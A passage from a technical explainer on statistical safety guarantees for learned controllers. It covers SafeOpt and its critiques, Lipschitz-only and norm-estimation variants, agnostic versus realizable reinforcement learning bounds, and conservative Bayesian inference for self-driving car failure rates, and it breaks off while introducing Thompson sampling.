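Suppose the engineers tune a single setting of the vehicle, a gain that multiplies every steering command. Let f(x) be the vehicle's safety margin on a fixed test course when the gain is x. A gain is safe if f(x) is at least zero, and each run measures f(x) with some noise. Without further assumptions, the vehicle could have a comfortable margin at a gain of 1 and crash at 1.01. The assumptions that rule this out are about the vehicle's own response, unlike a parametric form for the environments.

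### A limit on the slope

The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, which means that changing the gain by some amount changes the margin by at most L times that amount. Suppose the engineers measure a margin of 0.8 metres at a gain of 1, the measurement error is at most 0.1 metres, and L is 2 metres per unit of gain. The true margin at that gain is at least 0.7 metres, so every gain within 0.7/2 = 0.35 of it is safe, and the engineers can certify all gains from 0.65 to 1.35 after testing only one.

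If the constant is really 4, only gains within 0.7/4 = 0.175 of 1 are guaranteed to be safe. At a gain of 1.3, which the engineers believe to be safe, the margin could be as low as 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 metres. They can't detect the mistake from the measurement at a gain of 1, which is the same in both cases. Too high a constant only slows the engineers down. With L = 8, they would certify gains within about 0.09 of 1 and need more runs to cover the same range.

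### Gaussian process regression

The slope limit uses each measurement separately. Gaussian process regression combines all of them into one estimate of the function, with a measure of uncertainty at every point. It starts from a Bayesian prior over functions, under which the margins at any set of gains follow a joint bell curve. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the margins at two gains are correlated. One common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

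k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Updating the prior with data gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). After a single measurement y at x₁, with an assumed noise variance of λ, these are

μ(x) = k(x, x₁) × y / (1 + λ) and σ(x)² = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + λ)

For y = 0.8 and λ = 0.01, the estimate at the tested gain is 0.79 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Half a length scale away, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Two length scales away, the standard deviation is 0.99, almost the prior value of 1, so the measurement has little effect there. With more measurements, the same formulas apply in matrix form.

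If the prior describes the engineers' uncertainty about f, the Bayesian probability that f(x) lies within two standard deviations of μ(x) is about 95%. But the vehicle has one fixed response to its steering gain, and if that response is rougher than is typical under the prior, the interval can miss it far more than 5% of the time.

### An error bound for one fixed function

A frequentist bound uses the same μ and σ but multiplies the standard deviation by a factor β:

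Pr[ |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β × σ(x) for every x and after every measurement ] ≥ 1 − δ

The function f is fixed, and the probability is only over the measurement noise. The bound has to hold for all gains and at all times at once because each new trial depends on earlier results. One version of β that engineers can compute is

β = B + (R/√λ) × √( log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) )

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested gains, I is the identity matrix, and R limits the noise. Noise that never exceeds R in size meets the condition. The first term, B, accounts for what f may do between the tested gains, and the second accounts for the effect of noise on the estimate.

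B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. The RKHS norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), it is

‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Steep changes raise the norm quickly. A function that falls from 1 to −1 within one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25, and one that does so within a fifth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10. The norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. If the same fall happens over a distance of 0.1, the norm is at least 2.25 when engineers choose a length scale of 0.1, and at least 10 when they choose 0.5.

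The bound is therefore a frequentist claim that uses formulas from Bayesian statistics. Its proof does not assume that f was drawn from the prior. For the usual kernels and a continuous range of settings, the prior gives zero probability to the functions with a finite norm, which are the only ones the bound covers. The bound is still less robust than a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for any reference distribution fixed in advance. The engineers have replaced a belief about f with the factual claim that its norm is at most B, and if that claim is false, the error bound can be false too.

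### SafeOpt

In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses this bound to look for the best setting without trying an unsafe one. Researchers have since applied it and its variants to flying robots, robot arms and deep brain stimulation. It works as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting that the engineers know to be safe.
2. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every candidate setting from all measurements so far, and keep its overlap with earlier intervals for that setting.
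3. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some safe setting x satisfies (lower bound at x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h, where h is the lowest acceptable value.
4. Mark the safe settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound.
5. Mark the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set, because a result at their upper bound would certify at least one new setting.
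6. Try the marked setting with the widest interval, then return to step 2.

If the error bound and the Lipschitz constant are correct, every setting in the safe set is safe, so with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm never tries an unsafe one. It also finds the best setting it can reach safely.

β largely determines how far the algorithm can move. The next table shows step 3 applied to the measurement of 0.8 metres, with L = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and h = 0.

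| Source of the lower bound | β | Lower bound at the tested gain | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm bound of 10 | 13.7 | −0.57 m | none |
| Norm bound of 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.17 m | 0.09 |
| Fixed β, a common rule of thumb | 2 | 0.59 m | 0.30 |
| Noise limit alone | – | 0.70 m | 0.35 |

With a norm bound of 10, the algorithm has to test the same gain four times, measuring a margin of 0.8 metres each time, before it can certify any other gain. With the rule of thumb, it can move to another gain immediately, but nobody has proved that the resulting intervals contain f.

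### A norm that nobody knows how to bound

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of set β by a rule of thumb, typically to a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the safety guarantee. They acknowledge that a constant can work well in practice, as successful experiments on real robots show. But SafeOpt is meant for machines that must not fail even once, so engineers can't find a good constant by trial and error.

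The researchers' second objection concerns the norm bound, which the valid formula for β also requires. The RKHS norm can be expressed in many ways, and for some kernels it is a kind of energy that gives extra weight to rapid oscillations. Fiedler and his co-authors found no way to get a numerical upper limit from any of these expressions using what engineers realistically know about a machine. Measurements give only a lower limit. For example, if the values at two gains are 1 and −1, the norm must be at least a certain size, but a narrow spike between those gains could make it far larger. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, concludes that it is currently impossible to derive an upper limit from typical engineering knowledge.

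An experiment used 100 randomly generated functions, each with a norm of exactly 10, to test the effect of a wrong bound. Each method ran 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run and δ = 0.01. The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, which uses only a slope limit and a noise limit for safety.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | The same, worst function | Runs that never got started | Quality of the final setting |
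| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Slope and noise limits only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

(The quality is 100% for the best possible setting and 0% for one that is only just safe.)

With a norm bound of 2.5, an average of 0.86% of runs across the 100 functions included an unsafe trial, which is within the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each fixed function, and on the worst one 13.38% of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The average is the relevant figure for engineers who assume that their machine's function was drawn at random from the same source as the 100, which is a Bayesian assumption. For engineers who don't assume this, their one machine could have the worst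 function.

Assuming a very high norm as a precaution can keep a run from starting. In the table, two thirds of the runs never started when the assumed norm was twice the true one. Engineers also have little basis for judging which values are cautious, since they can't say whether a typical machine has a norm of 5 or 500.

The kernel also has to suit the function. If engineers choose too long a length scale, the true function may lie outside the kernel's space, and then no finite norm bound is correct. Many implementations adjust the length scale during the search, which the standard guarantee doesn't allow for.

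### Relying on the slope alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own method, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), changes only step 3 of SafeOpt. After measuring y at setting x, with noise of at most E, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

This calculation certified a radius of 0.35. If L and E are correct, all trials are safe with certainty rather than high probability. The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to try next, but an unsuitable kernel or β can now only waste trials.

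In the experiments, LoSBO found better settings than SafeOpt with the correct norm. However, the researchers computed the Lipschitz constant from the true function and added 10%, and they knew the noise limit because they had generated the noise. The results therefore show how well the method works with correct limits, but not whether engineers can find those limits. The researchers have not proved that LoSBO always explores enough to find a good setting, and they suspect that it can fail to do so in unusual cases.

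The noise limit is restrictive. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, 2.3% of measurements overstate the margin by more than 0.1 metres. The probability of at least one such error in 20 trials is 37%. Not every such error leads to an unsafe trial, but safety is no longer certain. The Gaussian process bound can handle bell-curve noise, and its intervals shrink as engineers repeat a measurement, whereas LoSBO subtracts the full E from every measurement.

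Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least interpret a Lipschitz constant and can sometimes derive one from physics or a detailed simulation. How plausible this is depends on the machine, and the obstacle vehicle is a difficult case. Suppose it passes a cylinder on the left at a gain of 1.0 and on the right at 1.1. If its path changes continuously with the gain, it hits the cylinder at some range of gains in between. If that range is narrow, f is steep near those gains, and runs at safe gains may not reveal this.

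Stability can cause the same problem. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. At a = 0.9999 the state shrinks towards zero, and at a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, the first system has reduced its initial state by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has enlarged it by about the same factor, although the two values of a differ by only 0.0002.

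### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues object that Lipschitz constants and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. They prefer to keep SafeOpt's statistical bound and estimate the norm during the search:

1. Generate 1,000 random functions that agree with all measurements so far, up to noise, and compute the norm of each.
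2. Sort the norms and discard a number of the highest. With the researchers' settings, the method may discard nearly 80.
3. Use the highest remaining norm as B. (A neural network can raise this value as an extra precaution, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.)
4. Repeat with every new measurement. As the data become denser, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate becomes tighter.

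The justification is similar to the rank argument in conformal prediction, but uses functions instead of runs. If the true norm and the 1,000 random norms are independent draws from the same distribution, the true norm is unlikely to rank among the highest. With the published settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that B has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. After accounting for the 1% error rate for the noise, the guaranteed probability of a search without unsafe trials is about 89%.

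Assuming that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random functions is a strong assumption, because the random functions are generated by a computer program. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they impose a prior on f and are essentially in a Bayesian setting. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, instead assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as high as the true norm. Neither assumption can be checked without knowing the true function. If the program rarely produces narrow spikes and the vehicle's margin has one, the estimated norm can be too low and the search can end in a collision.

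In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm for two of them, well below the permitted share. But the researchers built these functions by randomly summing kernel functions, much as the program does, so the test favoured the assumption. They also tuned a controller for a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe. The method can therefore work on hardware, but one successful search is little evidence of how often it would fail.

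The method can also estimate a separate norm for the region around each tested setting. Functions are often smoother where the machine is safe than where it becomes unstable, so a local norm can be much lower than the global one and allow larger steps. The assumption about random functions must then hold in every region.

### Designing a controller for everything the data allow

The methods described so far try one setting after another on the machine. Engineers can instead learn about an unknown component first, then design a controller that works for every version of it compatible with the data. *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) combines the Gaussian process bound with robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for a set of possible systems.

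1. Divide the system into a part with known linear equations and an unknown component φ that turns an input into an output.
2. Measure φ at a number of inputs and compute the interval μ ± βσ.
3. Find two straight lines through the origin that enclose all functions within this interval. Engineers call the region between them a sector.
4. Use a standard design method to find a controller that keeps the system stable for every function in the sector, and compute its worst-case performance.

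If the interval contains φ with probability at least 1 − δ, the stability and performance guarantees hold with at least that probability. No further statistical argument is needed, because the design method covers every function in the sector.

The researchers tested this on a simulated distillation column with one component replaced by an artificial function. The performance level is an upper bound on how strongly outside signals affect tracking error and control effort, so lower values are better.

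| Knowledge of the component | Slopes of the two lines | Guaranteed performance level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior knowledge only | −0.9 and 0.9 | 10.56 |
| 50 measurements, δ = 0.001 | −0.25 and 0.55 | 3.16 |
| True sector | −0.06 and 0.36 | – |

Fifty noisy measurements improved the guarantee by a factor of more than three. The kernel also encoded the prior knowledge that φ is zero at zero, so every function in its space has this property. If φ were not zero at zero, it would lie outside the space and the guarantee would be void.

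The improvement also depends on the norm bound B. The researchers set B to twice the true norm, which they knew because they had constructed φ. Engineers with a real column would have no way to derive B, so the objection in the critique of SafeOpt, which Fiedler and Trimpe later helped write, applies here too. The wide sector of −0.9 to 0.9 requires only a limit on the size of φ relative to its input, which engineers may know from physics. Engineers could also compute a sector from a slope limit and a noise limit, since the design method accepts any valid sector.

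### Learning with and without realizability

Reinforcement learning theory addresses a broader version of the same problem. The unknown is now a whole system with many states, and the learner has to find a good sequence of actions. Many guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true value function, or the true model of the system, belongs to a class that the engineers chose in advance. Agnostic guarantees make no such assumption. They promise only that the learned controller is almost as good as the best one in a given class Π:

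expected reward of the learned controller ≥ expected reward of the best controller in Π − ε

The agnostic guarantee is weaker if Π contains no good controller, but it requires less knowledge. A vehicle may drive well by a simple rule, such as turning away from nearby obstacles, even when the function that gives its expected reward in every situation is very complicated. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that engineers can turn any class of value functions into a class of controllers, one for each function, but can't generally do the reverse.

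Agnostic learning can require far more data. Li cites a result that for some classes any method needs on the order of

min( A^H, |Π|, |X| × A ) / ε²

samples, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run, |Π| the number of controllers and |X| the number of states. If the vehicle's 20 distance readings could each take only ten values, there would already be 10^20 states, so the last term rarely helps.

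The formula includes |Π| itself, whereas the bounds for the 50 steering rules grew only with the logarithm of their number, because the formula counts runs and those bounds counted obstacle fields. Testing every controller separately takes a number of runs proportional to |Π|. Alternatively, we can choose all actions at random and use each run for every controller that would have acted the same way. With two actions and 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches a given controller, which explains the term A^H.

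Under realizability, the number of runs can grow much more slowly. Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a growth rate of d³H⁴/ε², which doesn't include the number of states, for systems whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The table compares the two growth rates for two actions and ten features, omitting the 1/ε² factor.

| Steps per run | Agnostic, A^H | Linear and realizable, d³H⁴ |
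| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 160 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 6.3 billion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 billion |

The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors and scale the rewards differently, so only their growth rates can be compared. Realizability may not help at all for short runs, but for long ones it makes an otherwise impossible experiment feasible, though still large.

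Engineers can also reduce the agnostic number by restricting the controllers instead of making assumptions about the system. Li measures the size of a class by its spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that its controllers can reach at any one step of a system without randomness. If a reward is hidden at one of these pairs, each run can check only one of them, so the learner needs about that many runs. Suppose each controller takes action 1 in a single state of its own and action 0 everywhere else. For 20 steps, the spanning capacity of this class is 21, compared with about a million for all controllers. With a simulator that can restart from any state, the learner then needs few samples, but if every run has to start from the beginning, a small spanning capacity alone is not always enough. However, the best controller in such a small class may perform poorly.

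Realizability also affects how much a learner gains from an expert. Li considers an expert who can tell the learner the expected total reward after any action. If the class contains the expert's own controller, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the class's size and moderately with A and H. Otherwise, the number may grow in proportion to the spanning capacity, in which case the expert helps little.

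### A value function just outside the class

Guarantees that assume realizability can fail even if the assumption is nearly true. Suppose the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, and the closest function in the class misestimates each action's value by up to 0.02. If one action is better than another by slightly less than 0.04, this function may rank them in the wrong order. A controller that makes this mistake at each of 20 steps loses almost 0.8. The guarantee might give a bound of 0.1 on the loss with 99% confidence, and more data would not help, because the class contains no better function.

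A false realizability assumption can also harm exploration. Many realizable methods save runs by discarding value functions that contradict the data and never testing controllers that look bad under all the remaining ones. If the true function is not in the class, the remaining functions may all assign the best controller a low value, and the learner may never try it. Li notes that in some cases even mild misspecification makes the guarantees fail completely. An agnostic guarantee still holds in this situation, because it only compares the learned controller with the best one in the class.

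Choosing a larger class as a precaution can invalidate a method's guarantee. Many methods need a stronger condition than realizability, called Bellman completeness. It requires that if engineers use any function in the class to compute the values one step earlier, the result is also in the class. Adding a single function can violate this condition, because the class may not contain the result for the new function.

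Steier warns that applying the linear formula to the features of an arbitrary neural network can give engineers false confidence. He proposes a check in which engineers fit linear value functions to runs with random actions and measure the errors on data they set aside. If the errors grow with the length of the run, the linear class is probably wrong. Small errors are less conclusive, because a trained controller may reach states that random actions almost never do. Engineers who can tolerate some failures during testing can test the trained controller in fresh environments instead of relying on this check.

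## Bayesian beliefs about the failure rate

Engineers who test a finished controller in fresh environments need not assume anything about the system's structure, but they need many runs to show that failures are rare. Showing with 99% confidence that a vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 4,600 runs without a failure. The engineers usually know something about the vehicle before the first run. Its emergency brake code may be simple enough that they have checked every line, or earlier models may have driven for years without an accident. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge to reduce the number of runs they need.

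### What a complete prior adds

A Bayesian calculation normally starts from a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few engineers know enough to specify one. Suppose two engineers agree on a single statement, that they are 90% confident the vehicle's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

The first engineer spreads the 90% evenly over the rates from 0 to 1 in 10,000, and the other 10% evenly over all higher rates. After only ten clean runs, she is 99% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Under her prior, a vehicle that misses the goal fails in half of its runs on average, so ten runs would expose almost every such vehicle. The second engineer spreads the 90% in the same way but thinks that a vehicle that misses the goal would fail only slightly more often than once in 1,000 runs. He needs about 2,500 clean runs to reach the same confidence.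 Their shared statement gives no reason to prefer either number of runs.

Priors meant to express ignorance also affect the number of clean runs required. A uniform prior again gives nearly the frequentist number, but Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for people who want the data to dominate, requires only about 3,300. That is more than a quarter fewer runs, although engineers who choose it know nothing more about the vehicle. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review of ways to reduce test driving, point out that Jeffreys' prior puts relatively more weight on failure rates near zero than a uniform prior does.

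### The worst prior that fits

In 2011 Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor state only what the evidence supports instead of a complete prior. The method then finds the lowest posterior confidence given by any complete prior that agrees with this statement. Researchers developed it for safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to robots, where the data on catastrophic failures effectively consist of runs without any. The paper calculates conservatively because such data can only raise the operators' confidence.

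Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the kind of statement that the two engineers shared. With confidence θ, the failure rate is at most ε. The engineers want to claim a rate of at most p, where p is higher than ε. After n clean runs, their posterior confidence in this claim is

G / (G + B)

Both terms add up (1 − x)^n, the probability that a vehicle with failure rate x completes n runs without a failure, weighted by the prior. G covers the rates up to p, and B covers the rates above p. The worst prior makes G as small and B as large as possible:

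1. The share θ belongs to rates of at most ε. Within this range, a vehicle with rate ε is the least likely to complete n clean runs, so G is smallest if all of θ sits at ε.
2. The share 1 − θ belongs to rates above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would increase G, so the worst prior puts all of it above p.
3. Among the rates above p, those closest to p are the hardest to expose. B is therefore largest if the whole share sits just above p.

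This gives

confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / ( θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n )

which agrees with the failure-free case of the theorem that Zhao and his co-authors prove. For ε = 1 in 10,000, p = 1 in 1,000 and a wanted confidence of 99%, the formula leads to the following numbers. The last column shows how often a vehicle with a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000 would pass.

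| Confidence θ before testing | Clean runs needed | Chance that a bad vehicle passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1,834 | 16% |
| 90% | 2,663 | 7% |
| 80% | 3,564 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5,103 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7,543 | 0.05% |
| Classical test, no prior | 4,603 | 1% |

The belief reduces the number of runs needed only if θ is above about 61% and ε is well below the target rate. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, which is only twice ε, the engineers need about 24,000 clean runs even with θ = 0.9, while the classical test needs 23,000. No number of clean runs supports a claim below ε, because the belief allows all of the probability θ to lie exactly at ε.

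Nobody believes that the failure rate must be one of two exact values. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the partial statement represents the assessor's beliefs and the worst prior is a cautious reading of them. They also measured how much a complete prior can add. Under a uniform prior, a program that has handled 4,602 requests without a failure has a 99% probability of handling the next 46 without one. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the same claim required 46,861 requests without a failure. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior within the three ranges.

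### Two meanings of 99%

The 4,603 runs of the classical test and the 2,663 runs with θ = 0.9 are not strictly comparable, because the classical 99% limits how often a bad vehicle passes, while the Bayesian 99% concerns the vehicles that have passed.

Suppose a thousand types of vehicle each attempt 2,663 runs. Of these types, 900 fail once in 10,000 runs on average, and 100 fail slightly more often than once in 1,000. About 690 good types and 7 bad ones finish without a failure. Only 1% of the types that pass are bad, as calculated, although each bad type had a 7% chance of passing.

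If only half of the types are good, about 383 good and 35 bad ones pass, so 8% of the types that pass are bad. Engineers who wrongly assumed θ = 0.9 would still report 99% confidence in each type that passes, when the correct figure is 92%. The 7% chance that a bad type passes is correct whatever θ is, as long as the runs are independent, so engineers can report it next to the Bayesian figure for readers who don't share their belief.

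### Millions of miles without a death

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars and compared their results with a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the clean-record formula to calculate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it was at least as safe.

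For the conservative calculation, Zhao and his co-authors supposed that a manufacturer aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They treated each mile as an independent trial with the same risk, as the RAND study had done.

| Belief before road testing | Miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| None (RAND) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the goal is met | 69 million |
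| 10% confidence that the goal is met | 476 million |

By 2020 Waymo, a leading developer of self-driving cars, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Even the lowest figure, 69 million miles, is over three times that. A fleet slightly more dangerous than human drivers would complete 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, so a death-free record of that length adds little evidence. It raises the confidence from 90% to 95%, and the argument for the car's safety rests mostly on whatever justified the 90%.

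The reduction in test miles is more practical for vehicles with less demanding targets, such as farm machines in closed areas. With θ = 0.9, a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a target of 1 in 1,000, about 830 failure-free miles are enough for 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 in the classical test.

### After a death

Earlier versions of the method covered only tests without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with failures, which also requires prior knowledge of the lowest physically possible failure rate. They set this rate at one death in 10^15 miles, since a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. The next table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence.

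| Prior | One death, claim of at most 4.12 per billion miles | 43 deaths, claim of at most 8.72 per billion miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| Conservative, θ = 0.9 | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

(The paper also lists classical figures of 0.24 and 4.97 billion miles. These come from the RAND study's test of whether cars are safer than human drivers, which is a weaker claim. A frequentist bound for the claims in the table needs about as many miles as the uniform prior.)

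A death is strong evidence against a nearly perfect car. The worst prior therefore moves the share θ from the goal to the lowest possible rate, at which a death in 4 billion miles would have a probability of about 4 in a million. The required distance thus depends on the assumed minimum rate. If the engineers could justify a minimum of one death in 10^12 miles, the distance would fall from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. With no minimum above zero, no distance would be enough. Salako and Muhammad show that this happens whenever the partial prior is too coarse, and they consider the result correct, because beliefs that weak can't rule out a very unreliable system.

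If a death occurred just after the first 69 million miles, the manufacturer from the previous example would also lose its advantage. It would need almost 1.5 billion more miles without another death to make the original claim again.

### A new version or a new city

Manufacturers often want to use the record of an earlier version or another city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the engineers had 90% confidence in its goal. Let φ be their confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. For 95% confidence that the new version is as safe as a human driver, Zhao and colleagues' second theorem requires the following:

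| Confidence φ | Further miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | more than 170 million |

With φ = 100%, miles driven by the old version count as much as miles driven by the new one. With φ = 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the engineers' belief in the goal concerns only the old version, and they can apply it to the new one only as far as they trust the comparison. If they can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, it is better to assess it on its own.

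A longer record for the old version doesn't always reduce the testing that the new version needs. With φ = 99%, the formula requires no test of the new version if the old one has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles without a death. Above 14 billion miles, it requires tests again. This is because the worst prior includes a 1% chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver, and an extremely long record without deaths makes that case more plausible.

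Engineers might instead extrapolate a trend over many versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, using 51 months of Waymo data with 528 disengagements, in which control passed from the car to its human driver. After correcting several forecasting models for their past bias, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next disengagement. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for safety claims, because the latest software change may have broken the trend, and the models can't account for this before the next failure. Disengagements also depend on the drivers. If drivers trust an improved system more, they may intervene too late or not at all, which would lower the count without reducing the danger.

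Old recordings can support a narrower claim. Suppose an automatic brake must not brake without reason more than once per million kilometres. Every such intervention starts with a false prediction of a collision, but most false predictions don't trigger the brake. The engineers run the new software on recordings from older cars and find, at 95% confidence, that at most 1 in 100 false predictions would trigger it. They then have to show that the new car makes at most one false prediction per 10,000 kilometres. At 95% confidence, this takes about 30,000 kilometres of driving without a false prediction. The two 5% error rates add up, so the combined claim has 90% confidence. Testing that claim directly at the same confidence would take 2.3 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues, who describe this approach, warn that the estimate may be biased if the older cars' sensors lead to different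 kinds of false predictions, and that researchers still lack a way to show that the recordings are equivalent.

### Conservative for one question

The worst prior depends on what the engineers want to know. Suppose they have 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and observe 100 clean runs. For the claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. That prior gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 5,500. But a prior that puts the 10% at a rate of about 1% also fits their belief, and it gives an expected rate of about 1 in 2,000. Reporting 1 in 5,500 as the worst case therefore understates the expected rate by a factor of 2.7.

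Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake, and Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism relative rather than absolute. Engineers can avoid the mistake by choosing the question first and then using the theorem for that question, but they can't use one cautious prior for every question.

The method is also conservative only about the prior, and its formula assumes that runs are independent. Suppose that nine times out of ten, a run repeats the conditions and outcome of the run before it. The 2,663 clean runs then contain only about 267 different situations, and the worst-case confidence is 92% instead of 99%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the worst-case analysis to runs that may be dependent. The assessor states how confident they are that the outcomes are independent, positively correlated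 or negatively correlated, and the theorem gives the worst joint prior for the failure rate and the correlation. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

### Evidence for the belief

The most serious objection is that θ is hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems that met the goal, among those that passed similar checks. If 29 earlier systems all met it, and the new one comes from the same development process, engineers can claim at 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems do. But showing that a single system fails at most once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, so the record for all 29 would need nearly 900,000 runs. A company may have such a record from years of operation, but nobody has one for a new kind of learned controller.

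A separate safety system is a more promising source of prior knowledge. A monitor that only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop can be simple enough for conventional verification, even if a neural network does the driving. Engineers may then have reason to believe that the monitor contains no faults. Suppose they are 90% confident that it will never fail, and assume nothing else about its failure rate. A formula from Salako and Muhammad then gives a probability of at least 97% that, after any number of runs without a failure, the system will complete the same number again without one. Under a uniform prior, this probability is only about 50%. However, a single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault.

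Verification can also miss things, and engineers have to allow for this in θ. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, ask assessors to list specific reasons for doubt, such as incomplete tests or personal bias, and lower their confidence in the claim accordingly. They describe how to calculate the reduction as a research topic, and in many situations they expect a judgement in words rather than a number.

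ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driving functions, allows manufacturers to use "knowledge from prior vehicle programmes". In a review about driving systems in general, Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning such knowledge into a prior without adding uncertainties that nobody can reliably measure. They also note that small changes to a system can alter its behaviour so much that experience with its predecessor is no longer representative. They recommend a flat prior until a generally accepted method exists.

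Their discussion concerns complete priors. Conservative Bayesian inference removes part of the problem because engineers no longer have to invent a shape for the prior, but they still have to justify θ and ε, and for a new version also φ. A flat prior avoids these questions but ignores good evidence. With a flat prior, a manufacturer that has verified its emergency braking code line by line needs as many clean runs as one that hasn't.

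## Controllers that act on a prior that may be wrong

Some controllers use a prior to choose their actions while they are still learning. If this prior is wrong, the controller may perform badly and never collect the data that would correct the prior. In contrast, a prior about the failure rate affects what engineers claim about a finished controller, but not how it drives.

### Two routes through a warehouse

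Suppose a vehicle has to cross a warehouse 100 times and earns a reward of 1 for each success. The old route works half the time. The new route is either always clear or always blocked, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that it is clear.

A common way to learn in such problems is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. In each run, the controller does the following:

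1. Draw one hypothesis about the environment at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. Take the action that would be best if this hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the reward and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Here, the vehicle takes the new route with 1% probability in each run until it has tried it once, which settles the question. Runs on the old route provide no information about the new one, so this probability stays at 1% however long the vehicle waits.

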